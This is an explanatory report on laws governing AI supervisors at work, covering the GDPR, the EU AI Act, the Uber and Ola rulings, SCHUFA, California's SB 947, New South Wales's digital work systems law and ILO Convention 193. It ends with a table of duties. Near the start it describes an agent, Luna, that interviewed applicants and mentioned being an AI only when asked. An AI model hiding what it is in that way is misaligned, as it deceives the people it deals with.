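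Since 2 August 2026, a separate rule has required providers of AI systems that interact directly with people to design them so that people are told they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. An agent that interviewed applicants in Stockholm today and, like Luna, mentioned being an AI only when asked would probably break this rule. But the rule doesn't require disclosure of who owns the agent. It also doesn't help an employee whose manager copies a chatbot's decision into an email, because the employee never deals with the chatbot directly.

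### What counts as a human decision

Since 2018, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has given people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if these have legal or similarly significant effects. Exceptions exist, for instance where a contract requires such a decision, but the person can then usually demand human intervention. A company could try to avoid the rule by having an employee click "Approve" on each automated decision.

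In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled in cases that drivers had brought against Uber and its competitor Ola. Uber had deactivated drivers' accounts for alleged fraud and said that a specialist team had reviewed the cases its software flagged. A lower court had accepted this, but the appeal court found that Uber had not shown that the team's review was much more than "a purely symbolic act". Uber had not explained the reviewers' qualifications and knowledge, and it had not heard the drivers in person before deactivating their accounts.

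The court did not set a minimum number of minutes or reviewers, but under its reasoning the company has to show what its people did. Approving 200 proposals in an hour would therefore be very hard to defend. A written note of the one fact Joan checked would help, and so would a record of her conversation with the worker. European data protection authorities similarly say in their guidance that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

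In the same rulings, the judges also ordered Uber to explain how its software allocated rides and set fares, and Ola to explain how it used earnings profiles and "fraud probability scores". They rejected the argument that trade secrets justified withholding all of this information. So assigning work can itself be a significant automated decision, at least when it determines how much someone earns.

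In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice closed another loophole in the rule on automated decisions. In a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, it held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on the score to decide whether to make or end a contract. The case concerned a bank loan, but by the same reasoning an AI supervisor's recommendation to dismiss a worker may itself be an automated decision if the manager nearly always follows such recommendations.

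### California's law on dismissal

California chose a narrower target. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947, known as the No Robo Bosses Act, on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) forbids an employer to rely solely on an automated decision system when disciplining or dismissing someone. If the employer relies *primarily* on such a system, three duties follow:

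1. A person has to corroborate the decision. If that person can't, or finds the system's output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it.
2. The employer has to tell the employee in a separate written notice, with the name or contact details of a person who can answer questions.
3. On request, the employer has to describe the employee's own data that the system used.

The act doesn't define "primarily", and National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* expects litigation over it. The vagueness matters because a dismissed employee has no right to a notice if the employer decides that it relied mainly on something else. Once somebody shows that the employer used such a system for a "disciplinary or deactivation decision", the employer has to prove that it didn't rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. But an employee who never got a notice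 may not know that the employer used one. The quoted phrase also creates a small problem because it doesn't mention termination, although the end of the same clause does.

The human check is also weaker than in an earlier draft. In June 2026 the bill required an independent investigation, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947* (2026). The final version lets the reviewer corroborate the output with the same data that produced it. Suppose the warehouse's time clock runs ten minutes fast and the AI supervisor recommends dismissing Daniel for twelve late arrivals. Joan finds all twelve in the clock records and confirms the recommendation. To catch the error, she would have to talk to Daniel or look at another record, such as the door camera.

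The act sets a civil penalty of $500 per violation. A company that dismissed 100 people without a check would face a penalty of $50,000 if each dismissal counted once, a small sum for a large employer. The state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can also seek orders and damages. An earlier draft would have let workers sue on their own, but the legislature removed that provision, as the successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show.

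Newsom had vetoed a broader bill, SB 7, in October 2025. It would have required employers to give 30 days' notice before using such a system, according to Law360's *Calif. Legislators OK Requiring Oversight Of Workplace AI*. National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* reports that the bill also would have covered hiring, promotion and assignments, and independent contractors as well as employees. Newsom objected to what he called "unfocused notification requirements" on even harmless tools, and to a ban on using customer ratings as the main data for decisions. He also wanted to see how the state's coming privacy rules worked first, according to Elletson (2025), *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*.

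Those privacy rules partly fill the gap left by the veto. From January 2027, larger businesses will have to tell workers in advance when software replaces human judgement in significant decisions, which include assigning work. Human involvement counts only if the person understands the output, examines it along with other relevant information and has the authority to change the result. SB 947 has no comparable definition. Two other California rules affect AI supervisors. Regulations against discrimination by automated systems have been in force since October 2025, and from January 2027 AB 1883 bans AI surveillance tools that infer employees' emotions.

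Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to tell workers when they use AI in decisions such as discipline and discharge. ITPro's *California bans firing by ‘robo boss’* (2026) reports that a handful of other states are preparing laws like California's. Congress has passed no such law. In an executive order of December 2025, President Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy, so SB 947 may be challenged before it takes effect.

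### Work that injures people

A rule about dismissal does not help a picker whose target is too high. New South Wales, Australia's most populous state, approached AI supervision through workplace safety instead. Its parliament passed an amendment on 12 February 2026, according to Greenwood's *New Digital Work Systems Laws* (2026). The amendment covers any "digital work system", defined as "an algorithm, artificial intelligence, automation or online platform", as quoted in OHS Reps' *NSW Passes Digital Work Systems Act 2026*.

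A business must ensure, as far as is reasonably practicable, that such a system doesn't put workers' health and safety at risk. LSJ's *New WHS duties for digital work systems in NSW* lists the risks the business must assess, including excessive workloads, performance metrics, surveillance and discriminatory decisions. The business stays responsible even if another company's algorithm allocates the work, as the law firm Holding Redlich explains. The act also gives more powers to people who hold permits to enter workplaces and investigate suspected safety breaches.

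This is better suited than California's act or the EU directive's rules on closing accounts to the danger of an AI supervisor that raises the pace of work every month. A regulator wouldn't have to wait for a dismissal or prove that software made the decision alone. However, the phrase "reasonably practicable" leaves room for dispute about how slow a safe pace is, and the core duties begin only on a date the government sets by proclamation.

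### A treaty on platform work

The International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency in which governments, employers and workers negotiate labour standards, adopted Convention No. 193 on 12 June 2026 by 406 votes to 8, with 36 abstentions. According to Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026), it is the first global treaty to set binding standards for gig work, and it covers pay, safety, social security, employment status and algorithmic management. It applies to self-employed people as well as employees (Eurofound, *Adoption of ILO Convention No 193*, 2026).

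The convention is binding only on countries that ratify it. Ius Laboris' *ILO adopts global standard on platform work* (2026) points out that governments still have to decide whether to do so. The large majority in the vote shows broad agreement that platforms need rules, but some governments that voted for the convention may never ratify it.

### The dispute between employers and unions

California's Chamber of Commerce and its allies argued that SB 947 would burden businesses of every size, regulate low-risk tools and expose businesses to costly lawsuits over any misstep. They also warned that it would discourage the use of software that can reduce bias in human decisions. The Chamber had argued against the 2025 bill on the grounds that covering contractors would make them more expensive for small businesses to use.

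The cost of checking a dismissal seems modest, since a careful employer would examine the personnel file anyway. The fear of litigation is better founded, because a company can't be sure what "primarily" means until a court decides. The point about bias has some merit, since managers have prejudices too, but the act lets an employer keep using the software and requires only that a person confirm its recommendation before a worker is dismissed.

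The union coalition behind SB 947 argued that "robot bosses" cause fatigue, burnout and injuries, and cited Amazon's speed quotas. It also cited the Resume Builder survey of managers, in which 20% of those who used AI for decisions about staff let it decide without human input. If its respondents are typical, the survey supports a law on dismissals. The injuries support a law like New South Wales's better than they support SB 947, which sets no limit on the pace of work. In the debate over the ILO convention, *Historic victory for platform workers*, from the transport workers' federation ITF, argued that platforms "shape, organise and govern" work and don't merely connect people. Courts consider much the same question when they look for control to decide who is an employee.

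The final compromise in California protects only employees, which leaves out contractors, the workers whom software is most likely to dismiss. The June draft still covered contractors and the "deactivation" of their accounts, and Uber and Lyft were among its registered opponents. The signed act protects a warehouse worker in Los Angeles but not a driver who works as a contractor. In the EU, the directive protects drivers instead, and warehouse workers have to rely on the GDPR and, from December 2027, the AI Act's high-risk rules. In December 2025 the European Parliament asked the Commission to propose rules on algorithmic management for all workers, which would narrow that difference.

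### Duties by jurisdiction

| Rule | Whom it protects | Main duty | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: GDPR | Anyone whose data a company processes | No significant decision by software alone, with exceptions; explain the logic | In force since 2018 |
| EU: AI Act, disclosure | People who deal directly with an AI | Make clear that it is an AI | In force since 2 August 2026 |
| EU: AI Act, high-risk systems | Workers whom AI evaluates, monitors or assigns work by behaviour or traits | Inform workers, provide competent oversight, keep logs | Pending until 2 December 2027 |
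| EU: Platform Work Directive | Platform workers, including most self-employed ones | Explain the systems, review decisions, have a person decide on closing accounts | Pending; national laws due by 2 December 2026 |
| California: anti-discrimination regulations | Applicants and employees | Don't discriminate through automated systems | In force since 1 October 2025 |
| California: privacy regulations | Workers at larger businesses | Give notice before software replaces human judgement in significant decisions | These duties pending until 1 January 2027 |
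| California: AB 1883 | Employees | Don't use AI surveillance to infer emotions | Pending until 1 January 2027 |
| California: SB 947 | Employees | Have a person corroborate discipline or dismissal based primarily on software, and notify the employee | Pending until 1 July 2027 |
| Illinois: Human Rights Act amendment | Applicants and employees | Give notice of AI use in employment decisions; don't discriminate through it | In force since 1 January 2026 |
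| New South Wales: digital work systems | Workers, whatever the size of the business | Keep software that allocates work from endangering health and safety | Passed; core duties start on a date set by proclamation |
| ILO: Convention No. 193 | Platform workers in countries that ratify | Meet standards on pay, safety and algorithmic management | Adopted; needs ratification |
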